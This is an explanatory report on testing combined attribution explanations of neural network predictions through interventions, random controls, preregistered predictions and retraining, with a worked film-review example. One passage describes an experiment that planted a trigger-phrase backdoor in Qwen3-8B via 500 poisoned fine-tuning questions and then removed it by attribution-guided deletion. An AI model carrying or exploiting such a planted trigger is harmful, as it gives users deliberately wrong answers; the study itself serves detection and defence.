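# Testing a combined explanation of a model's prediction by changing the cause it names

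## The three kinds of attribution and how they are combined

A neural network's prediction has causes at three levels: the training examples that shaped the model, the parts of the input that led to this output rather than another, and the components inside the model that computed the output from the input. Attribution methods work on one level at a time, scoring each candidate cause by how much it contributed to the output. A combined explanation includes causes at two or more levels and a proposed connection between them. Researchers test it by changing one of these causes, holding everything else as fixed as they can, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

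Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the film review "great movie, 6/10" as positive. A combined explanation might be that the model learned to infer sentiment from numerical ratings in its training reviews, that the "6/10" triggered this learned behavior here, and that one particular component carried the number's effect to the output. Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

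### Parameters, activations and components

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by running the model on examples, using a loss function to measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset. After training, the parameters are fixed and are the same for every input. Activations are the values the model computes while producing an output, so they differ from input to input. Deleting training examples and retraining therefore changes the parameters, while editing an input review changes only the activations.

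Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running list of numbers for each token's position, the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each layer $\ell$ reads the stream $h$ and adds to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

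where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. The attention term is a sum over several attention heads working in parallel. Each head weighs the positions in the text against one another and moves information between them. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Because the layers add their results, a researcher can take out one head's contribution and let the run continue. Later layers then read a changed stream, so the effect on the output need not match the size of what was taken out.

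Single neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few for any one input. These directions are called features. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the name is a guess about what the feature means. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal role.

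A classifier gives every possible label a score, and a language model does the same for every possible next token. The margin is the score for the actual output minus the score for the main alternative. Suppose the model gives our review 3.0 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative", a margin of 2.0, and deleting the rating reduces the margin to 0.5. The label is still "positive", but the margin has fallen by three quarters, an effect we would miss if we recorded only the label.

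### What each kind of attribution measures

Data attribution tries to identify the training data that led a model to produce a given output. One widely used method, the influence function, estimates how the output would change if training had given a particular example slightly more weight. It uses gradients and the curvature of the loss, so it does not require retraining the model. Searching the training corpus for text that matches the output can find a passage the model may have memorised, but a match does not measure how much that passage affected the output.

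Input attribution is used to identify which parts of an input triggered the output. Integrated Gradients, a standard method, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank input, and moves in small steps towards the real input. At each step it takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input part, and adds up the gradients for each part. The scores sum to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline.

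Researchers use component attribution to find which parts of a model computed its output. In causal tracing, a form of patching, they run the model normally, then on a corrupted input that spoils the answer, and then on the corrupted input again with one component's activation copied from the normal run. The component's score is how much of the original output this restores.

None of the three kinds of attribution can replace the others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives the example of a map that highlights the stripes in a picture of a zebra. The map doesn't show whether the model learned stripes from zebras or from something unrelated in its training set. Data attribution might find the right training image without showing which part of it mattered. Neither the map nor data attribution shows which layers or heads the model used to make the prediction.

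### The case for a shared method

The three kinds of attribution developed in separate research communities. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they differ mainly in what they attribute a prediction to, and that all three use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The table below shows the paper's classification, reduced to one method per cell.

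| Technique | Input | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion: cover part of an image and rerun the model | Leave-one-out: delete one example and retrain | Causal tracing: restore one activation in a corrupted run |
| Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching: estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient |
| Linear approximation | LIME: remove varying sets of words and fit a linear model to the outputs | Datamodels: train on many random subsets and fit a linear model to the outputs | COAR: predict the effect of ablating a set of components by adding up their scores |

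The methods in the bottom row are the clearest example. Each treats the candidate causes as switches and predicts the output by adding up the weights of the switches that are on. The columns differ in what is switched and in how much computation each data point requires, from one run of the model for LIME to a whole training run for datamodels.

Methods that share a technique also share its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues note that leave-one-out scores miss interactions between training examples, and that COAR abstracts away the relationships between components. If an output depends on two causes acting together, additive scores can misdescribe it in the same way at every level. So when three sets of scores all point to film ratings, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly if all three come from gradients of the same trained model.

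Zhang and colleagues also report opposing views that the fields have done well separately, each with its own aims and comparisons, and that some methods, such as component methods built on sparse autoencoders, fit none of the three techniques. Neither point weakens the claim about technique much. The larger gap, which they acknowledge, is that they leave to future work how to use the three kinds of attribution together, when these support or contradict one another, and how patterns in training data come to be represented in a model's neurons.

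### What makes an explanation combined

A combined explanation attributes one prediction to causes at two or more levels, such as a set of training examples $D$, a set of input parts $I$ and a set of components $C$, and includes claims about how those causes are linked. When all three levels are included, the usual claims are that training on $D$ made $C$ respond to inputs like $I$, that $I$ drove $C$ in this run, and that the response of $C$ raised the margin.

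Three separate explanations don't cover how their causes are connected, and those connections can decide whether an account is true. Suppose the rated reviews taught the classifier to use ratings, the "6/10" raised the margin, and a certain attention head contributed to the output. Suppose also that this head carried information about the word "great", while the rating affected the output by another route. Each attribution is correct and would pass a test at its own level, but the combined explanation is false because it wrongly includes that head in the rating's route to the output.

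Some recent work studies the links directly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces components to the training examples that shaped them, and *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) connects training examples to a simple rule over sparse-autoencoder features.

### An early case: tokens inside training examples

The film-review example comes from *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* by Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021). They wanted to find artifacts in classifiers built on the language model BERT. Artifacts are correlations in a training set that do not belong to the task. Their method retrieves the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the tokens responsible for that influence. One version finds these tokens by taking the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's tokens. If a model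 wrongly called the hypothetical tweet "yo! that's sick" toxic, the method could retrieve the training tweet "shut up!" and highlight the exclamation mark.

This joins two kinds of attribution, but the tokens it highlights are in the training data and may not appear in the input. It names no component. By the definition above, it is a combined explanation only if someone also claims that the same feature in the new input triggered the output.

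A case from Bacha and George, who carried the idea over to images, is small enough to solve by hand. The rule to learn is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and the model is ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Every training point but one lies on the first axis and so carries no information about $x_2$. The exception is $(0, c)$. For a test point $(0, t)$ the fitted model predicts

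$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2+\lambda},$$

and an exact decomposition assigns all of it to that one training point. The further step assigns all of it to the point's second coordinate. Deep networks allow no such exact accounting, which is why their attributions need checking.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked this by editing 100 test reviews that all contained a rating. Deleting the rating flipped the predicted label in 9% of them. Replacing each rating with ten minus itself flipped 34%, and setting it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38%. Deletion and inversion both change the same named cause, but inversion flips more labels, plausibly because the rest of a review usually supports the same label as the rating. Removing the rating then has little effect, while inverting it pushes the prediction the other way.

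Masking the word "white" flipped the toxicity label in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it, and masking "trash" did so in 5.0%, compared with an average of 1.8% for a random token used as a control. On a reading-comprehension task, changing questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer but reversed only 23%. These are rates over many inputs, so they show what the models tend to rely on but do not establish the cause of any single prediction.

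The main experiments did not include a removal test, which would have meant deleting the highlighted training examples, retraining the model and checking it again. They also did not include an intervention on a component. In a user study with nine graduate students, artifacts were planted in the training reviews, but only to give the students a right answer to find. Students who saw the combined highlights found the planted artifact 47.0% of the time, against 31.6% with input attribution and 3.7% with influential examples alone. This is good evidence that the combined highlights help people find artifacts, but the experiments did not test the claim that the highlighted training examples taught the model its habit.

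Bacha and George came closer to testing the role of the training data. They paired 50 test images with 20 influential images each, kept only the most influential pixels of each influential image, filled in the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the model for one more step on the result. With 20% of the pixels kept, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when a random 20% were kept. At 70% the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment shows that the most influential pixels can help teach the model something relevant to the test image. It doesn't show that the model had learned its prediction from them, because the influential images came from a pool held out of the original training.

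### Why scores and agreement do not establish a cause

Consider two classifiers that see only whether "great" and "6/10" are present in a review. The first outputs 1 (positive) only if both are present, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, and the second outputs 1 if either is present, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. For a review that contains both expressions, Integrated Gradients with a blank review as the baseline gives each expression a score of ½ in both classifiers. Deleting the rating changes the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 but leaves the second's at 1. The edit therefore reveals a difference between the classifiers that the attributions don't show.

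Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about changes near the actual input. It covers input-attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, that are complete (the scores sum to the difference from the baseline) and linear (parts that do not interact get the scores they would get alone). For model classes as flexible as ordinary neural networks, these scores can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when one feature changes. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. The theorem has exceptions, such as linear models, and does not cover attribution to training data or components. When the question is well defined, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model many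 times with the feature changed.

Component scores have a similar weakness when they come from gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes these scores as approximations of causal effects that take little compute but are sometimes unreliable. Patching takes one run per component, and a complete causal account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs because their effects do not simply add up. Scores from actual patching or leave-one-out retraining are better supported because they come from an intervention, but only for the particular change made.

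Agreement between attribution methods is not a substitute for a test. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared how several methods rank the tokens of the same inputs, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On film reviews, with a small transformer, the correlation between LIME and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT was only 0.07. The highest correlations were 0.55, between Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP built on it, and 0.48, between DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP built on DeepLIFT. The methods that agreed most shared part of their computation, so their agreement is not evidence that they had found the cause. Neely and colleagues conclude that no method has been justified as a standard for the others.

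Disagreement between methods proves just as little by itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with different baselines or different ways of removing a feature compute different quantities, so we should not expect their results to match. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) treats its attribution scores for sparse-autoencoder features as correlational and tests causation separately, by switching features off or strengthening them and measuring what happens to the language model's behaviour.

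Even an intervention requires choices, as the 9% and 34% for film ratings showed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness, an explanation's accuracy about the model's behaviour, is incomplete as a requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which alternatives it concerns and how strictly it must hold. For a combined explanation, that means choosing the output measure, the change to each named cause and the procedure for producing the changed model or run before looking at the result.

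## Turning a combined explanation into predictions that can fail

The claim that a classifier "relied on the rating" is hard to refute. If deleting "6/10" halves the margin, the claim looks right, but if the margin hardly moves, someone defending the claim can still say that the model relied on the rating only a little. The claim becomes testable once it includes a specific prediction, for example that deleting the rating will lower the margin by at least 1.0.

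In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that a falsifiable claim about a model's internals requires a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They think many current claims don't meet these requirements. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours, or works on one input but not on a similar one, and several features can seem to drive the same behaviour. They also discuss Leavitt and Morcos's (2020) complaint that attention heatmaps and similar pictures build intuitions about a model without producing hypotheses that an experiment could disprove.

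### What to fix before the test

A usable prediction gives the direction of the change, its minimum size, what should stay the same, and the result that would refute the explanation. Direction matters because a large change in the wrong direction also counts against the explanation. If deleting "6/10" raised the margin for "positive", the rating would affect the model's output, but by pushing it towards "negative". Without a minimum size, any small fall could be counted as support.

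Predicting what should stay the same helps detect interventions that simply damage the model. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses this kind of prediction to test sparse-autoencoder features that may signal a broken grammatical rule. The experiment runs each sentence with nothing changed, with the candidate features set to zero, and with an equal number of random features set to zero. If the candidates signal violations, zeroing them should change the probability the model gives to ungrammatical sentences but not to grammatical ones. A change in both would suggest that the model had just become worse at language.

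Researchers have to fix the numbers early because these tests are easy to repeat. An ablation can take seconds, so a researcher can try several heads, replacement values and output measures and report only the combination that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that low cost makes registering a plan in advance more necessary, in reply to critics who call it pointless when an experiment costs a dollar. It also proposes that researchers disclose their pilot runs and label exploration as exploration. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, makes a similar case for numerical pass marks: a claim that misses one has failed, and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires a report to state what results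 would have changed its conclusion. The report gets full credit only if it also states whether the evaluators registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party.

### Comparing the effect with random controls

The effect of an intervention is the measure after it minus the measure before it. For the margin $m$,

$$E = m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}.$$

When the intervention removes a cause, a negative $E$ means that the cause had been supporting the output.

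The effect can mislead when read without a control. In an image-classification experiment in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues gave a fifth of the training images wrong labels, used attribution methods to find the images that most harmed correct predictions, deleted those and retrained. One of the methods was TracIn, which compares the gradients of a training example and a target at several points during training. Deleting the top 1% of its list lowered test accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, which alone would suggest that those images were useful. But deleting a random 1% lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, so TracIn's choice did about 1.0 point better than the control. At 10%, TracIn's deletions raised accuracy by 3.2 points and random ones lowered it by 1.7. Li and colleagues regard the 1% results as unstable, because small disturbances can change which images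 rank at the very top. Accuracy is measured over many predictions, but a test that measures a single margin also needs a control.

With several random controls, we can use both their mean effect $\bar c$ and their standard deviation $s_c$:

$$E-\bar c \qquad\text{and}\qquad z=\frac{E-\bar c}{s_c}.$$

The difference measures how far the effect exceeds that of a random intervention, and $z$ measures how unusual that difference is. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested whether a small set of features was enough to restore a language model's answer, on a scale where 1 means the answer's original probability fully returned. The chosen features scored 1.05. Random sets of the same size, drawn 20 times for each example from a wider set of features, averaged 0.45 with a spread of 0.35. A score of 0.5 would therefore be close to what random features achieve, though it might look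 like a partial success.

With few controls, the standard deviation is a rough estimate and a rank is safer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula that carries over to random controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If the prediction is that the margin will fall, and $n$ controls have effects $c_1,\dots,c_n$, then

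$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: c_i\le E\}}{n+1}.$$

If the named cause were another random draw, it would have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of producing the largest fall among $n$ controls and itself. The smallest possible $p$ is therefore 0.048 with 20 controls and about 0.09 with 10. This constrains removal tests, where every control requires another training run.

The same work uses the formula to compare a trained model with randomly initialised copies of it. On film reviews, simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations predicted sentiment better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 random copies, so beating chance was not evidence of anything BERT had learned.

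The choice of random controls can determine whether an explanation passes a test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested circuits, which are sets of connections between components that researchers believe carry out a task. They required knocking out a circuit to do more damage than knocking out at least 90% of random circuits, at a 5% error rate. With 100 random circuits, that means doing more damage than at least 96 of them. All four circuits found in trained transformers passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits came from the whole model, and so could include parts of the circuit under test, a circuit for completing Python documentation failed. For a single prediction, it makes sense to draw controls from outside the named cause and to match them on anything else that could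 change the margin.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) builds the control into the score. The researchers deleted attributed training images, retrained the image generator, and regenerated the original pictures from the same starting noise. Their score is the chance that a picture changes more after this deletion than after a random deletion of equal size, so 0.5 is no better than random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method scored 0.835, while picking training images that resembled the output scored 0.613. However, they deleted the images attributed to all the pictures at once, so a change in one picture may come from deleting images attributed to another.

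### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes the cause and checks whether the output changes. A sufficiency test adds the cause where it was missing and checks whether the output appears. For example, deleting "6/10" from a review tests necessity, and adding it to a neutral review tests sufficiency. For a model component, ablating it tests necessity, and patching its normal activity into a run on a corrupted input tests sufficiency. For training data, the necessity test is to delete the examples and retrain, and the sufficiency test is to add them to a training set that lacks them and retrain.

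"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in logic. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features sufficient if activating it improves reasoning and necessary if suppressing it makes reasoning worse, and notes that neither result establishes logical sufficiency or necessity. Sufficiency and necessity here also come in degrees, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) measures them as changes in the gap between two probabilities, such as those of "are" and "is" after "The keys", which is close to using a margin.

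A cause can easily pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. The necessity test replaced selected components and checked whether the original answer changed. The sufficiency test restored those components in a run where the model saw only a grey image. In one set of questions about capital cities, the selected components represented the country. Restoring them recovered about 85% of the answers, but the components were both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of the examples. In roughly 70% of the examples, therefore, the components could supply the answer but the model could also reach it without them, which is consistent with redundancy.

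The two tests can also rank input features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) had language models list three input features behind a decision, and compared their order with the measured effect of each feature. On a task of recommending an advisor, Sonnet 5's order had a correlation of 0.571 with necessity and 0.273 with sufficiency. An explanation should therefore make clear whether it is a claim of necessity or sufficiency. "The review was negative because of the rating" usually implies that the margin would have been lower without the rating, so passing a sufficiency test would not be enough to support it.

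### The specification behind an effect

"How much did this training example matter?" has no single answer, even for a researcher with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues define the influence of example $k$ on a query $q$ as

$$I_{\mathcal S}(q,k)=\mathbb E\big[B(q;\theta_k^{\text{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\big],\qquad \mathcal S=(B,\mathcal P,\mathcal T).$$

This is the behaviour measure after the intervention minus its value before, averaged over any randomness in training or evaluation. $B$ is the behaviour measure, such as the loss or the margin. $\mathcal P$ is the intervention, such as deleting the example or giving it more weight. $\mathcal T$ is the counterfactual training process that turns the changed data into a changed model, such as full retraining or one further gradient step. $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ are the original model's parameters, and $\theta_k^{\text{cf}}$ are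 the changed model's parameters.

Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters in a setting where they could compute most of the effects exactly. They trained a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. This model has a single best set of parameters, so retraining it fully always gives the same result. They ranked 1,000 training examples by influence on each of 1,000 queries, changed one element of the specification at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of examples the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs.

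| Element changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and margin | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and the correct label's score alone | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Deleting an example and raising its weight very slightly | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Deleting an example and raising its weight 10,000 times as much | 0.771 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 |
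| Training process | One gradient step and an estimate of full re-optimisation | 0.043 |

A $\tau$ of 0.408 means that the two rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order. In 43% of cases, an example helped when measured by loss but hurt when measured by the correct label's score, or the reverse. Both sets of effects were exact, so approximation cannot explain these differences. The 0.043 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the re-optimisation ranking came from a linear estimate with a damping term added for stability, and part of that disagreement could be estimation error.

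Li and colleagues prove that switching from one measure to another leaves the exact ranking unchanged if one always rises when the other does. In a classifier with two labels, the loss depends only on the margin, so the loss and the margin would give the same ranking for a review classifier. The score for "negative" alone could still give a different ranking.

Li and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B, an open language model, shows how a poor choice of measure affects an actual removal test. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context and the answer was wrong. Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and the right answer, and the remaining 4,000 had no trigger. On test questions with the trigger in the first context, the model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9% of the time. They then ranked the training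 examples with TracIn, deleted the top 500, and retrained the model with the same random seed and settings.

| Examples deleted | Share that were poisoned | Planted answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, using the score of the answer | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 50% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the explanation text | 11% | 79.5% |
| Random | 11% | 80.9% |
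| All 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |
| All 500 harmless trigger examples | 0% | 81.1% |

The first three rows used the same attribution method, number of deletions and retraining, and differed only in the measure used for ranking. The whole-response figure varied widely between the three seeds. The result is convincing because the two controls, random deletion and deletion of the harmless trigger examples, had no effect. The cause was therefore the trigger's pairing with a wrong answer in that context rather than the phrase itself.

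The effect was also far from proportional to the number of true causes deleted. Another attribution method found 22% of the poisoned examples, and deleting the examples it selected left the rate at 79.5%. TracIn with the answer's margin found 75%, and deleting its selection reduced the rate to 5.1%. So the predicted size of the effect depends on how complete the named set is, and deleting a set that contains a fifth of the true causes can have too little effect to show that it contains any. These rates cover 500 test questions with a planted cause, which is an easier case than a single natural prediction.

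### Extending the specification to inputs and components

Li and colleagues define the three elements only for training data. This report extends them to the other two levels with little change. The behaviour measure can be the same margin at every level, which makes the effects comparable. The intervention becomes an edit to the input or a replacement of a component's activity, and a procedure for producing the changed run takes the place of the training process.

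The specification for an input edit has to state which tokens change, whether anything replaces them, and that the same model reads the result. It also has to state whether the model writes a new response or scores the old one if the output is long text. The specification for an ablation has to state the replacement value, the text positions where it is applied, and whether later layers recompute their activity or keep their original values.

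An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that such details matter as much for components as for data. They tested one circuit for comparing years and another for working out who receives an object in a sentence. When they replaced the original activity with activity from a similar input, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. The claim that the circuit matters more than a random one is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

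### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a classifier reads a 60-word film review, mostly about a slow first hour, that ends with "3/10". It outputs "negative" with a margin of 2.4. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to link "3/10" with "negative" from 300 training reviews containing that rating, nearly all of them negative, that the rating triggered this link here, and that one attention head carried the rating's effect to the output.

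Suppose the explanation claims that the rating accounts for at least half of the margin, and that the head carries at least half of the rating's share. The rating's share is then at least 1.2, and the head's is at least 0.6. The researcher writes down the following predictions before running anything.

| Claim | Intervention | Predicted effect on the margin | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Delete the 300 reviews and retrain | −1.2 or lower | Retrain 20 times, each time without 300 random reviews that lack "3/10" but have the same mix of labels |
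| Input | Delete "3/10" | −1.2 or lower | Delete 20 other random spans of the same length, one at a time |
| Component | Replace the head's activity with its average over the training reviews | −0.6 or lower | Do the same to 20 other random heads, one at a time |
| Link from data to input | Delete "3/10" in the retrained model | Between −0.3 and 0.3 | Delete "3/10" in the 20 control models, where the margin should still fall by 1.2 or more |
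| Link from input to component | Run the full review, but give the head the activity it has when "3/10" is missing | −0.6 or lower | Do the same to the 20 random heads |
| Link from data to component | Repeat that patch in the retrained model | Between −0.2 and 0.2 | Repeat it in the 20 control models, where the margin should still fall by 0.6 or more |

The control deletions match the mix of labels because removing 300 mostly negative reviews could lower the margin for "negative" whatever the reviews contained. Where the table lists a predicted fall, the fall must also be larger than the fall under any of the 20 controls, which gives a $p$ of 0.048. The researcher also predicts that, across 200 other negative reviews with no rating, neither deleting the training reviews nor ablating the head will change the average margin by more than the random controls do.

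The combined explanation fails if any of these predictions fails. Running six tests therefore doesn't make a false pass more likely, as it would if passing one were enough. The tests in the first three rows are necessity tests, so a true cause with a backup could fail them. Even then, the explanation's claim that the margin depended on that cause would be wrong.

Suppose deleting the training reviews changes the margin by −1.5, while the controls average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so $z$ is about −4.7. Deleting "3/10" changes it by −1.4, and the controls average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so $z$ is −4.8. Ablating the head changes it by −0.9, and the controls average −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so $z$ is about −5.7. Each intervention lowers the margin more than any of its controls does. If the three explanations were separate, the researcher could stop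 here and report success at every level.

In the tests of the links, deleting "3/10" changes the retrained model's margin by only −0.2, but lowers the margin in the control models by 1.3 on average. This supports the claim that the 300 reviews taught the model to use the rating. But giving the head the activity it has without "3/10" changes the margin by just −0.1, well short of −0.6, so almost none of the head's contribution to the output depends on the rating. Ablating the head also lowers the average margin on the 200 unrated reviews by 0.7, far more than ablating the random heads does, so it probably responds to complaints such as the one about the slow first hour.

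The patch in the retrained model also changes the margin by −0.1, which is within the predicted range. This result doesn't support the combined explanation, because a prediction that an effect will disappear can be tested only if the effect existed before retraining. This leaves a smaller combined explanation that links the training reviews to the rating without the head. The control runs might also show that the same patch on another head lowers the margin by 0.8. Adding that head to the explanation after seeing this result would be exploratory, and the new explanation would need a test whose result nobody has seen, such as patching that head in the retrained model.

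## Removing the attributed training data and retraining

In the film-review example, the researcher tested the training-data claim by retraining the classifier without the 300 rated reviews. This is the most direct check on the training-data part of a combined explanation. It also takes the most compute, because every measurement requires a training run, and two runs on identical data can give the same review different margins.

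### The steps of the test

The test starts from one prediction and an output measure chosen in advance, such as the margin.

1. Score every training example for its contribution to this prediction and rank the examples.
2. Delete the top $k$.
3. Train a new model on the remaining data with the original procedure.
4. Measure the same output on the same input.
5. Repeat with several seeds, and do the same for models trained on all the data and for models trained without $k$ random examples.

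A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, write the effect of removing a set $S$ as

$$\mathcal I(S)=\ell_*(\hat\theta^{\setminus S})-\ell_*(\hat\theta),$$

where $\ell_*$ is the loss on the chosen input, $\hat\theta$ the original parameters and $\hat\theta^{\setminus S}$ the parameters after retraining without $S$. Finding the most influential set of a given size would mean comparing every such set, which is out of reach. Most methods therefore score examples singly and take the top of the list. Tailor and colleagues point out that this over-counts near-duplicates, so a list can fill up with copies of one review and leave out a different review that mattered as much.

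*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the test to single outputs. For each sentence a model generated, the experiment deletes the top-ranked training examples, retrains from scratch and compares the sentence's loss under the original and retrained models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) adds a random control, though it ranks the data for 50 passages at once. It removes 50 to 300 blocks of text from the fine-tuning data of GPT-2, a small language model, and for each seed also removes the same number of blocks in a random order.

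A brittleness test records only whether the prediction flips. The researcher deletes more and more of the top-ranked examples to find the smallest number that changes the label. The result is easy to understand, for example that the classifier would have called a review positive without these 40 training reviews. But it depends heavily on the starting margin, and a prediction with a margin of 0.1 may flip after any retraining. Comparing the share of seeds that flip with the share that flip after random deletions is more informative than a single flip.

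### Influence functions as a forecast

An influence function forecasts the result of the removal test without retraining. The derivation, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give it, starts from a model at the minimum of the average loss $\mathcal L$ over $N$ examples. Subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon$ of example $k$'s loss $\ell_k$ moves the minimum to a point where $\nabla\mathcal L=\varepsilon\nabla\ell_k$. For a small move, $\nabla\mathcal L$ is roughly the curvature matrix $H$ times the change in parameters, so the change is $\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell_k$. Full removal corresponds to $\varepsilon=1/N$, which gives the forecast for a measure $m$ such as the margin:

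$$m(\theta^{\setminus k})-m(\theta)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_k.$$

Each factor describes one part of what retraining would do:

- $\nabla\ell_k$ is the direction in which the loss on example $k$ rises fastest. While the example was in the training set it kept the parameters from moving that way, and without it they can.
- $H^{-1}$ determines how far they move. Where the curvature is high, the other examples resist the change and the move is small. Where the loss is flat, the move is large.
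- $\nabla m$ converts the move into a change in the margin. If the parameters move in a direction that doesn't affect this input, the forecast is zero.
- $1/N$ is the example's share of the average loss.

The formula is accurate for small deletions but can be badly wrong when the deleted set holds much of the evidence for a prediction. Suppose a model with a single parameter, trained with squared error, predicts the average of ten ratings, five 9s and five 1s, so it predicts 5. The formula forecasts that removing one 9 changes the prediction by $(5-9)/10=-0.4$, and the true change is $-0.44$. Removing all five 9s changes it by $-4$, but the five forecasts add up to only $-2$.

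Deep networks also break the assumption that training ended at a unique minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that $H$ may then have no inverse, so practical methods replace it with an approximation, the Gauss–Newton matrix, plus a damping term that makes it invertible. This changes what the scores estimate. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that the scores often matched leave-one-out retraining of neural networks poorly, but matched the proximal Bregman response function much better. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this function as the result of raising or lowering the loss on one example while penalising changes to the model's parameters and to its other outputs. The scores therefore estimate the effect of a small, local adjustment to a trained model, and an example can score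 highly even if removing it and retraining from scratch would have little effect.

### How well forecasts predict retraining

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each and record the chosen output $f(S_j)$. They also have the attribution method forecast each output, usually by adding up the scores of the examples kept or removed. With $M$ subsets,

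$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\big([\hat f(S_j)]_{j=1}^{M},\,[f(S_j)]_{j=1}^{M}\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the results. A score of 1 means that the method ordered every retrained model correctly. Papers normally report an average over many test inputs.

The best results come from computing the influence exactly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiate the output backwards through every step of the training run. This measures how the output responds to each example's weight without assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained a small image classifier, their forecasts had an LDS of 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and earlier methods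 did no better than guessing. The forecasts became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

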